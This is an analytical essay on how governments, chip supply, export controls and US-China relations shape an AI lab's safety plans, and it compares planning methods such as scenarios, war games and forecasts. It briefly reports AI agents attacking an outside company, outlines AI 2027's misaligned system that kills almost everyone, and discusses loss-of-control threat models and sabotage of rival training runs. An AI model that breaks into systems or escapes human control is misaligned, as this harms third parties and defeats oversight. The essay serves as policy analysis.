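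The first argument for centralizing AI development is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing their model weights. A single project would also end races among American companies and could apply the same safeguards everywhere.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, compare a national project with other arrangements and rate the risks as follows.

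| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings come from two people who think AI escaping human control is the default outcome. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would rate the first column differently, but the comparison between the first two rows is still useful. By these ratings, a national project lowers the risk of misuse, raises the risks of war and tyranny, and does not change the risk that worries Karnofsky most.

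Forethought cautiously argued against centralizing in its 2024 essay *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* It was unsure how a single project would affect racing and security, since it would remove domestic rivals but might alarm China, and would be a more tempting target for spies. It was more confident that one project would concentrate power, because no other Western developer could check it and it would be closely tied to the executive. It recommended working to make either arrangement go well.

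### Whether one project lengthens the lead

The *L* + *d* formula for Magma's room for delay answers part of this. Suppose an American rival is 3 months behind, a Chinese one is 6.5 months behind, and neither would wait. Magma can delay for 3 months. If it merges with the American rival, it can delay for 6.5 months, even though no company's progress has changed.

Pooling computing power might add to this. Three equal companies that combined their chips could run a training job three times as large. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of three equals about eight months of growth. The gain comes only once, and the merged project would need time to produce it. If merging staff, software and data centers stopped progress for six months while the Chinese company continued at its old speed, the lead would first shrink to two weeks.

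Private investment might also disappear. Investors have paid for today's data centers because they expect to profit from them, and a project that kept its best models secret would have little to sell. Congress would then have to replace that funding every year. On the other hand, secrecy would leave Chinese developers without new American models to copy.

Nationalization could leave the danger from racing unchanged if it replaces a commercial race with a contest between two hostile states. In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, teams that don't know anyone's capability take less care as the number of teams times their enmity rises. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 therefore take exactly as much care as two teams with an enmity of 1, since the product is 2 in both cases. Merging the companies looks better if China is already racing as hard as it can, and worse if an American Manhattan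 Project would persuade China to start its own.

### Who decides when Magma waits

Under state control, officials would decide how to use the months of delay. A president could make every American developer wait at once, which no company can do, and this would help Magma more than almost anything it could negotiate. But the president could also forbid a delay. In the Pentagon dispute, the company wanted more limits than the government did. If Qian is right about Washington, officials might have a longer lead and still refuse to use it for safety.

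Staff would lose some of their influence. In 2026 researchers could sign public letters, resign and talk to reporters, and OpenAI's researchers apparently helped stop a launch. People who work on classified projects can go to prison for revealing what they know. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who usually can't get security clearances, so a project might also lose some of its best safety staff at the start.

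The Manhattan Project shows how dissent can fail under secrecy. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused published surrender terms. They sent the petition through official channels, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing.

Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a central project is a good idea, proposes several ways to avoid this. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause without waiting for their superiors. Someone who objected to a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case. Congress would create a board of technical experts that would have to approve any new model before the project trained it. She also suggests copying CRITIC, the system that American intelligence agencies use for urgent warnings. In its first year,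 CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These safeguards would need a law, or at least a willing president, and should be designed before the project exists. Outside scrutiny would be harder to preserve. METR could investigate the July attack because OpenAI gave it access, and Anthropic's prospectus showed how little of its research compute went to safety. A secret project would publish no such findings or figures, and only a few members of Congress might learn what it was doing.

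For a company choosing between technical work in its lab (A) and building state capacity (B), the kind of government intervention matters as much as its likelihood. The Pentagon dispute was an intervention, but it did not extend to Anthropic's laboratories, and technical safety work there was about as valuable in October as in January. Only an intervention that puts officials in charge of the research makes A as weak, and B as strong, as in the invented example. A planner who treated every designation or share purchase as this kind of intervention would move resources to B too early. The company can also protect A against a takeover by writing down its safety procedures so that new managers could use them, and by having some of its safety staff get clearances in advance.

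### Why full ownership remains unlikely

The US government has usually taken control of companies rather than buying them. President Wilson took over the railroads in 1917 to move troops and supplies, and the government returned them to their owners in 1920. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he needed authorization from Congress.

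Price is another obstacle, because the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. Buying Anthropic at its listing price and OpenAI at its reported valuation would cost about $2.75 trillion, or roughly 40% of annual federal spending. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories are part of much larger businesses that the state has no reason to run. Politicians in both parties also tend to credit competition for America's lead in AI. The voluntary White House Accord suggests that Trump sees no need for anything stronger.

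Cheng and Katzke add that officials can get most of what they want more easily than by nationalizing AI companies. Officials care about weapons, cyberattacks and keeping technology from China, and they can influence all three through contracts, export rules and security requirements without running the companies' commercial products.

The main objection is that these reasons assume ordinary times. If a president believed that one company was about to build something decisive, few people in Washington would treat its share price as an obstacle, and lawyers would look for a way to take control of it. Ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a federal workforce to replace the private contractors who screened airline passengers. A collapse in AI share prices could also make a company cheap to buy.

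This objection is strong about control but weaker about ownership. A frightened president would want to decide what the company trains and who can use it, and could probably do so under the Defense Production Act or an emergency law before Congress could agree on a price for buying the company. Magma might keep its shareholders and its name while its leaders followed the government's orders.

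## Taiwan, chip export controls and other geopolitical shocks

A president could order every American developer to wait, but no order could restore the supply of chips if the factories that make them stopped. Magma's plan relies on those factories without mentioning them. Most of the processes described so far build up over months or years, so a planner who extends the present trend will be roughly right for a while. A geopolitical shock breaks the trend. Chip shipments from Taiwan could grow every month until a blockade begins and be close to zero a few weeks later, and a planner could not have predicted the drop from the earlier figures.

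Karnofsky's defense of early arrival works fairly well against breaks such as a Taiwan crisis. If the chance of a crisis starting is 3% a year (an invented figure), it is about 6% over two years and 26% over ten, so someone planning for transformative AI in two years might reasonably leave the possibility out. But the yearly chance may not stay constant. If China's leaders believed America was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI trained on Taiwanese chips, they would have a new reason to cut off the supply, and that reason would be strongest during the decisive period.

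### Where the chips come from

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, and the consultancy BCG estimated that Taiwan had 69% of world capacity for logic chips more advanced than 10 nanometers in 2022. They projected that this share would fall to 47% by 2032, while America's would rise from zero to 28%. For the newest generations of chips, the usual estimate of Taiwan's share is around 90%.

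TSMC began volume production in Arizona in late 2024, a generation behind its best plants in Taiwan. At the start of 2026, it planned to make 3-nanometer chips there in 2027 and 2-nanometer chips by the end of the decade. A finished AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to fast memory. Most of this packaging is done in Taiwan. The packaging company Amkor expects its new Arizona plant to start production only in early 2028. The memory comes mainly from South Korea, which faces a threat from North Korea. A plan for the next two years should therefore assume that other plants cannot replace Taiwan's, while a plan for 2032 could partly rely on them.

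### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

| Crisis | What China does | Effect on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Its coast guard inspects ships and turns some away | Delays, which China can tighten or relax |
| Blockade | Its navy and air force stop most trade | Plants stop when power or materials run out |
| Invasion | It lands troops | Production probably ends for years |

*How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, describes a Chinese coast guard operation that makes ships file Chinese customs papers. China could do this without firing a shot, so other governments would find it hard to decide when to intervene. Chips usually leave Taiwan by air, so a quarantine of its ports might not stop chip exports at first.

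A blockade could shut down Taiwan's chip plants by cutting off the fuel for their electricity. In *Lights Out?* (2025), CSIS ran 26 war games and found that Taiwan's natural gas, which generates nearly half of its electricity, would run out in about ten days. In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), CSIS ran 24 games of an invasion set in 2026. Taiwan usually survived with American and Japanese help, but the United States lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The results depend on the designers' rules, so these games are better for finding weak points, such as the gas supply, than for predicting who would win.

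In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output, and that a blockade of the island would cost about 5%. China would lose 16.7% of its own output in a war and 8.9% in a blockade. These losses are a strong reason for its leaders not to start either one.

Official judgments of the danger differ partly because some concern China's military capability and others its intentions. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In March 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027. The two judgments are compatible because a country can prepare for a war without having decided to fight it, but neither includes a yearly probability that planners could use.

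Shocks elsewhere can matter too. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, threatened shipping from the Gulf, including from Qatar, which had been supplying roughly 30% of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas. In March, Amazon reported that drones had damaged its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

### Who keeps the lead when chips stop

If a country's supply of new chips stops, its installed chips keep running. Suppose its computing power normally grows 2.2-fold a year. Without new chips, it would stay flat or shrink slightly as old chips fail. If better methods still cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, effective compute, which combines the two, would grow about threefold a year instead of 2.2 × 3 = 6.6-fold. On a log scale, that is about 58% of the old pace. As with flat investment, the real pace would probably be lower.

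If effective compute grows 6.6-fold a year, a follower 6.5 months behind has a little over a third of the leader's effective compute. The next table uses these invented growth rates to show how the gap changes.

| Who loses new chips | Leader's yearly growth | Follower's yearly growth | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.6 times | 6.6 times | 6.5 months |
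| Both | 3 times | 3 times | 11 months |
| Only the leader | 3 times | 6.6 times | Catches up completely after about 16 months |
| Only the follower | 6.6 times | 3 times | 20 months, after a year of this |

For the first few years, a Taiwan crisis would probably look most like the case in which both countries lose new chips. China's own chip plants would keep running, though from a much smaller base. Suppose American companies have 160 units of compute and Chinese companies have 10, which matches the roughly sixteenfold advantage mentioned earlier. If Chinese plants add 4 units in the first year and double their output every year, while America adds nothing, China passes 160 units in the sixth year. America would therefore keep its lead in compute for several years but could lose it in a longer crisis, unless the plants in Arizona and elsewhere expanded first.

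If every developer slowed down equally, an American rival three months behind Magma would need about five months to reach Magma's current position. A crisis could therefore let Magma delay for longer while making most of its other problems worse. It would also come with less warning than a fall in investment. Advance orders protect developers when investors pull back, but an order for chips that TSMC has not yet made would be of little use during a blockade.

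### Export controls up to November 2026

Export controls let one government restrict another country's supply of chips. America has used them to cut off new chips only to the follower, China. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. But in December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is two generations behind its newest, to approved Chinese customers.

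The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, then began reviewing applications for such chips case by case, having previously presumed it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sellers could ship China at most half as many chips as they shipped to American customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States and were subject to a 25% tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

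The number of American chips that reached China depended on Beijing's decisions as well as Washington's. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* cites House committee data showing that American officials approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But Beijing restricted imports to encourage its companies to use Chinese chips, and Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of this generation of chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. A planner who modeled only Washington's decisions would have overestimated China's supply.

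Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The rule that BIS issued on November 16 is meant to close this route. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that they know will give a Chinese-owned company computing power above a set threshold. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license. Suppliers also need licenses for most sales to Singapore,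 Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) adds the Institute's estimate that smuggling would provide another 7% of China's compute by the end of 2027. If Washington closed both routes, China would have about 40% less compute than expected. With compute growing 2.2-fold a year, this would set it back by almost eight months. If half of the supply still got through, the setback would be about three and a half months, so enforcement matters at least as much as the text of the rule.

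The rule also has legal and political weaknesses. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of a split within the government. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. A company that sued could cite both facts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also formally ended the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, which officials never enforced, and with it a specific control on exporting the weights of advanced models. A plan that relies on export law to keep Magma's weights in America would need another legal basis.

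### Two weeks in November

Officials had been debating remote access for some time, but the rule came out during a scandal and just before a summit.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 11 | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive |
| November 16 | BIS issues the rule on remote access |
| November 17 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200-type chips to China |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen, and the rule takes effect |
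| November 23 | Nvidia reinstates Huang |
| November 24 | China extends its pause on a minerals ban |

Huang, who had been the most prominent opponent of chip controls, resigned after the reports about his relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China. IBTimes UK's *Trump Lands in China Saying US Won't 'Insult' Beijing Over Chips* notes that nobody has publicly established that she was an agent, and China denies it. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump publicly called for Huang's return the day before the board voted, and said afterwards that the attorney general had no evidence of unlawful conduct. Huang's reinstatement did not cancel the rule or restart the H200 sales, so Washington's policy remained stricter than in October.

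China could retaliate by restricting mineral exports. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips, and about 80% of its natural graphite. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban a year later under a trade truce. According to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*, the truce rested on an understanding that Washington would impose no new technology curbs while China kept supplying the minerals. China's Commerce Ministry said the November rule violated what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the ministry nevertheless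 extended the suspension of its ban until January 27, 2027.

The Shenzhen meeting was friendly, but it is unclear how much it settled. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned chips. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. The wider truce expires on January 10. The Straits Times quotes the Fudan University scholar Zhao Minghao as saying Beijing retains a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further on chips.

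No planner could have predicted the scandal, but American chip policy had already changed direction several times since 2022. Anyone planning for the next two years should expect at least one more reversal, and should not assume that China's compute supply will stay as it is today.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Export controls slow a rival down without attacking it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would go further. No state can safely sprint for dominance through AI, it argues, because rivals would sabotage the attempt. They would be at that state's mercy if the project succeeded, and if its makers lost control of the system, the disaster could reach them too. Rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then move up to attacks on power supplies and finally missile strikes on data centers.

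Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the great powers' situation. To make the standoff more stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers away from cities, and allow some inspection. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because they think it would invite the attacks they describe.

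A state sabotages a rival's project if *q* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the chance that the project gives the rival dominance, *D* is the state's loss if it does, and *C* is the state's expected loss from the sabotage, including the risk of war. With *D* at 100 and *C* at 30, the state attacks once *q* passes 30%. A government that wants to avoid attack must therefore keep its rivals' estimate of *q* below that level.

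One difficulty is that nobody can observe *q*. Unlike a nuclear test, which seismometers can detect, a breakthrough in AI might look no different from routine work in a data center. If spies need three months to notice a decisive advance and saboteurs need another two to prepare, a project that goes from ordinary to decisive in four months will be finished before they act. Barnett and Scher think that other states can probably observe projects well enough today, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They also point out that a project's security has to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to watch it and break in. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high. They rate the risk of loss of control as medium, compared with high if lightly regulated private companies develop AI, because the threat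 of sabotage would slow development.

Sabotage might also achieve little, because a company can keep copies of its weights and its researchers keep their knowledge. A six-month setback may not be worth the risk of war. States have attacked weaker countries' nuclear programs, such as when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. But the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it. China is now a nuclear power, so *C* is far higher. Deterrence by sabotage seems most plausible when the sabotage is covert, because a state can spoil a training run and deny having done it.

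If Magma holds a finished system for 6 to 24 months, as in Karnofsky's plan, a foreign government that finds out has up to that long to attack it. Letting outsiders confirm that Magma is testing the system, and not using it to gain an advantage, would lower that government's estimate of *q*. Better security helps against theft but makes this harder for outsiders to confirm.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

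Talks could make such misjudgments less likely. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The American side calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Global Times reported that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that, according to the Chinese account, both sides also pledged to cooperate more on AI.

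An incident channel would be useful immediately. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American cyberattack. Washington could correct that with a call, but only if it knew the truth, and OpenAI itself did not link the attack to its models until a week after the attack ended. The channel would therefore depend on how well companies detect and report such incidents.

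A channel also works only if the other side answers, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023. The present dialogue depends heavily on good relations between the two leaders, and neither government has announced any limit on AI development. For now, the talks are a reason to expect fewer accidental crises, but not to expect Chinese developers to wait longer.

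### What survives a crisis

| Karnofsky's recommendation | If Taiwan's chips stop | If America and China are close to war |
|---|---|---|
| Put alignment first | Holds, with less compute to spare | Holds, but the military may claim the chips |
| Protect model weights | Holds | Becomes more urgent |
| Make deals or merge with rivals | Easier at home | Works only among allies |
| Let IAIA monitor projects | Easier, since few new chips appear | Splits into rival blocs |
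| Use aligned AI widely for defense | Limited by scarce chips | China may mistake it for preparation to attack |
| Suppress dangerous AI worldwide, by force if necessary | Riskier | Could start the war |

A crisis would disrupt work inside the company least, because alignment research and security don't need any foreign government's consent. Forcible action would become unworkable first. In Karnofsky's scenario, IAIA recommends it only when the danger is extreme, but in a crisis China would have to judge whether a cyberattack on its data centers was meant to prevent a catastrophe or to win a war. A limited version of this option might remain workable if the two sides agreed beforehand on what each will treat as dangerous and how it will prove a claim.

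For breaks, Dewar and colleagues' rule about when to act favors early hedges. An invasion would probably give weeks of warning, since China would have to gather ships and troops, but that is too little time to build a chip plant. A quarantine might come with almost no warning. Magma could add a term to its contracts now that keeps a fixed share of its installed compute for safety research if deliveries stop. Without such a term, its product teams, its customers and the Pentagon would compete for the same chips in the first days of a blockade, when safety staff would have the least influence.

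## Methods that let politics vary inside a safety plan

A contract that reserves chips for safety research during a blockade prepares Magma for one political change. To plan for many, its leaders need a way to let politics vary without writing a scenario for every possible change. Planners and forecasters have four methods for this, and one case is enough to compare them. Suppose a company tells the American government that it is a year away from transformative AI.

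### Plans sorted by political will

A planner can write a separate plan for each level of political will, meaning how much delay and cost governments, companies and publics will accept to reduce AI risk. Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans this way in *Plans A, B, C, and D* (2025). The AI Futures Project uses similar labels for the options it expects an American president to face, and Mowshowitz lists five of these options in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The last column below adds Magma's leads from the earlier example, 3 months over an American rival and 6.5 months over a Chinese one, neither of which would wait.

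| Plan | What the American government does | How long Magma could wait |
|---|---|---|
| D: Race to superintelligence | Lets the companies race | 3 months, though nobody asks it to |
| C: Burn the lead | Has American developers spend their lead over China on safety | 6.5 months |
| B: Fight China | Sabotages Chinese projects to gain time | 13 months, if sabotage halves China's speed |
| A: Coordinated slowdown | Makes a deal with China | As long as the deal lasts |
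| S: Shut it all down | Stops frontier development | As long as the ban lasts |

The planner estimates how likely each row is and asks what would be worth preparing for it. Technology for checking what a foreign data center is doing matters most under Plan A. The ten concerned employees in Shlegeris's example are in something like Plan D and need techniques they can use without executive approval.

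The level of political will also affects what goes into each plan. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 plan a*, a reader wanted governments to stop AI researchers from sharing new methods. One of the plan's authors replied that this would harm free speech and public understanding, but that he was open to it if the political will appeared.

Political will can move between rows quickly, which is the weakness of this method. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in August 2026 that the companies had until recently said they would follow roughly Plan D. Then about 1,000 employees signed the July letter on pacing, and OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but in November it postponed a training run. Each row also assigns a single level of will to a whole country. Neither Plan C nor Plan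 D describes the Pentagon dispute well, because the company wanted more limits than its government did.

The planner's probabilities for the rows may also be unreliable. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* divides the options into seeking a slowdown and making a race go well, and observes that people's choice between them depends partly on whom they know. The method therefore gives the company that is a year from transformative AI five possible government responses but no good way to tell which one to expect.

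### Scenarios with governments as characters

A scenario writer has to explain why a government chooses one response over another. The best-known attempt is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote it one period at a time, asking what would most likely happen next, then discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, the leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and about six months ahead of the best Chinese developer.

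In AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain briefs officials on its progress for months. In late 2027 a newspaper publishes a leaked memo suggesting that the company's newest system is misaligned. The government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders only after the leak, and the story splits according to how that committee votes. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the system because China is close behind, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it stops using the system and has researchers build a safer one. The president uses the Defense Production Act to move rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which lengthens the lead over China. People survive, though the committee ends up with enormous power.

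The part of the story set in 2026 can now be checked. It was about right on how far China lagged in AI, and OpenBrain's revenue for the year, $35 billion, was the right order of magnitude for a leading developer. The politics matched less well. In the story, China's leader starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were still competing with one another. The story also has a 10,000-person protest in Washington, while the real opposition happened mostly in town councils and local ballots.

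Other scenario writers develop several futures rather than one. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consulted experts and used morphological analysis to develop the five futures in *Advanced AI*. They listed the main uncertainties, gave each several possible values, and built scenarios from combinations that fit together. Several futures cover more possibilities, including one where AI's capabilities stop improving, but a single story is better for checking whether each step could follow from the one before it.

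### What Plan A asks of governments

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's road map from July 2026, recommends a course of action in the form of a scenario. Kokotajlo calls the method "scenario scrutiny", because many plans fall apart once somebody works out year by year how to carry them out. The American government makes good choices by assumption, while other governments pursue their own interests. The main political steps are:

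1. Congress passes a modest AI transparency law in 2027.
2. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates commit themselves to different plans.
3. In 2029, about a year before the companies would otherwise have built superintelligence, the new president proposes a deal to China.
4. Both countries declare their chips, stop training new models while they negotiate, and move the chips to data centers that each side can inspect.
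5. Companies resume training under a limit on capability that the two governments raise together. They publish their methods but not their models' weights.
6. In the mid-2030s the governments hold AI at about the level of the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment until around 2040.

The first step barely changes the situation, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare he may regret this. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it would be easier to achieve and would make a deal with China more likely.

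In the *Introducing Plan A* scenario, China might accept the deal because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project running on the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive, so neither side has to trust the other. The two countries also build new data centers where the rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each would destroy its own computers to keep them out of the other's hands.

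A complete halt would avoid much of this machinery, but the AI Futures Project expects one to collapse within a decade or so. The precedent is the START nuclear treaties, which limited American and Russian weapons for about thirty years before they lapsed.

### How critics judged the politics

Some critics rejected the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that its makers mean well, but says its controls on computing violate the spirit of constitutional protections for speech and privacy. He would reconsider if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff and a real risk of losing control.

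Others doubted particular steps. Kyle Corbitt could not see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in Canada. Mowshowitz thinks the money could persuade them, but the November ballot results on American data centers suggest that it might not. A commentator called Yishan argued that China might accept equality with America but not an agreement that locked in American superiority. If so, the scenario's assumption that America is well ahead could make the deal's terms harder to settle.

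The most serious gap concerns politics inside the United States. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the plan's prediction of "strong opposition" from the leading AI companies, then notes that the plan doesn't pursue the problem because it assumes America acts well. A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement asked why no candidate in the scenario's 2028 election proposes taking over the companies, which would be simpler to explain to voters than a treaty with China. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, complained that it is hard to tell which events are goals and which are there for realism.

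Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A was that too many unlikely things had to go right. This is a fair worry, but multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent would exaggerate it. If five steps each had an independent 50% chance, all five would happen about 3% of the time. Suppose instead that the steps are possible only after a severe crisis, which has a 20% chance, and that each then has an independent 90% chance. Each step is then only 18% likely overall, but all five happen about 12% of the time. Greenblatt also thinks Plan A is unlikely but argues that a partial version would still help. Nate Soares doubts the alignment work would succeed but hopes the attempt would produce evidence that persuades leaders to choose a shutdown.

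For the company that is a year away, Plan A gives a definite answer, which is that the president negotiates with China. But Plan A assumes that the president would want to negotiate, and Magma most needs to know whether that is true.

### Games with human players

In a game, people other than the writer decide what each government does. Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) first devised Intelligence Rising, in which each player or team runs a major government or AI company. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years, totaling almost 200 hours. They saw races between players destabilize the game's world, and company and national interests diverge. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep, and unexpected crises could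 drastically change a game's course.

RAND's "Day After" exercises are closer to the case of the company a year from transformative AI. Each exercise presents an immediate national crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and someone playing the president's national security adviser leads the participants as they work out what the crisis means (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four groups took turns acting as the committee of cabinet-level officials that advises the president on security, and each had to recommend a response.

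RAND uses the discussions to find out what a government would need. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better monitoring of how dangerous technology spreads, early warning of disease outbreaks and stronger counterintelligence, along with "playbooks" for using them. A playbook written beforehand would let the government respond faster.

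There are several reasons not to treat a game as a forecast:

- The players risk nothing. A real president might lose an election or a war, and has months of advice from lawyers and donors that a game lasting an afternoon leaves out.
- The designers choose what can happen. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* gives two of the game's three purposes as making transformative AI feel plausible and teaching lessons from AI governance research. Players who discover that racing is dangerous may partly be discovering the rules.
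- Results from a few groups say little even about players. If all four groups in an exercise recommended the same thing, this would still happen about one time in twenty if such groups chose it only 47% of the time.

Repeating an exercise more times solves only the last problem. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports hundreds of simulations, but a mistake in the design would affect every run. RAND's Rich Girven, in an article on the exercises, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Real decision-makers can also ignore a good game. In September 1964, senior American officials took part in a Pentagon exercise, SIGMA II, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up. The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam six months later.

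Games are more useful when the designers change one thing at a time. They could tell every group that a company claims to be a year from transformative AI, and tell a randomly chosen half that independent evaluators agree. If the half told about the evaluators recommended much tougher measures, Magma would have some reason to bring in evaluators before going to the government. The difference between the halves is more trustworthy than the measures either one recommends, because both play under the same artificial conditions.

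### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can quantify a government's likely response by answering conditional questions, such as "If a major AI incident occurs in 2027, will a binding law follow within a year?" They estimate the chance of a law twice, first supposing that the incident happens and then that it doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed doing this with betting markets that return the stakes if the condition is never met. The first estimate can also serve as *q* in the formula for incident responses.

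The wording of a forecasting question matters. Suppose somebody had asked in January 2026 whether a binding rule would follow within a year if an AI agent broke into an outside company. Google's May break-ins did not become public until September, so forecasters would have had to decide whether the year started at the break-in or at its disclosure. They would also have had to decide whether a rule about renting chips to Chinese companies counted.

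The difference between the two estimates can mislead as well. Imagine that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow next year. In a fast year there is a 60% chance of a major incident and a 20% chance of a law. In a slow year the chances are 20% and 5%. Suppose that incidents have no effect on laws at all. The chance of a law after an incident is then

(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 16%,

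compared with 10% if there is no incident. A planner who read the gap as the effect of incidents would be wrong, because both incidents and laws are more common when AI moves fast. Asking forecasters to assume a particular speed of progress would remove this error, but add another condition.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its conditions are met, so each added condition leaves fewer questions to score. If each question's conditions have a 20% chance of being met, forecasters need about 100 questions to get 20 results. Many questions about transformative AI will also not be resolved in time.

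For the company a year away, a usable question might be whether, within six months of its announcement, the government would forbid it to train or deploy new models without permission. The starting estimate should probably be low, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years by April 2025, and Congress had passed no licensing law by December 2026. But a specific claim backed by test results is much stronger than those predictions, so the estimate should rise if independent evaluators confirm the company's claim.

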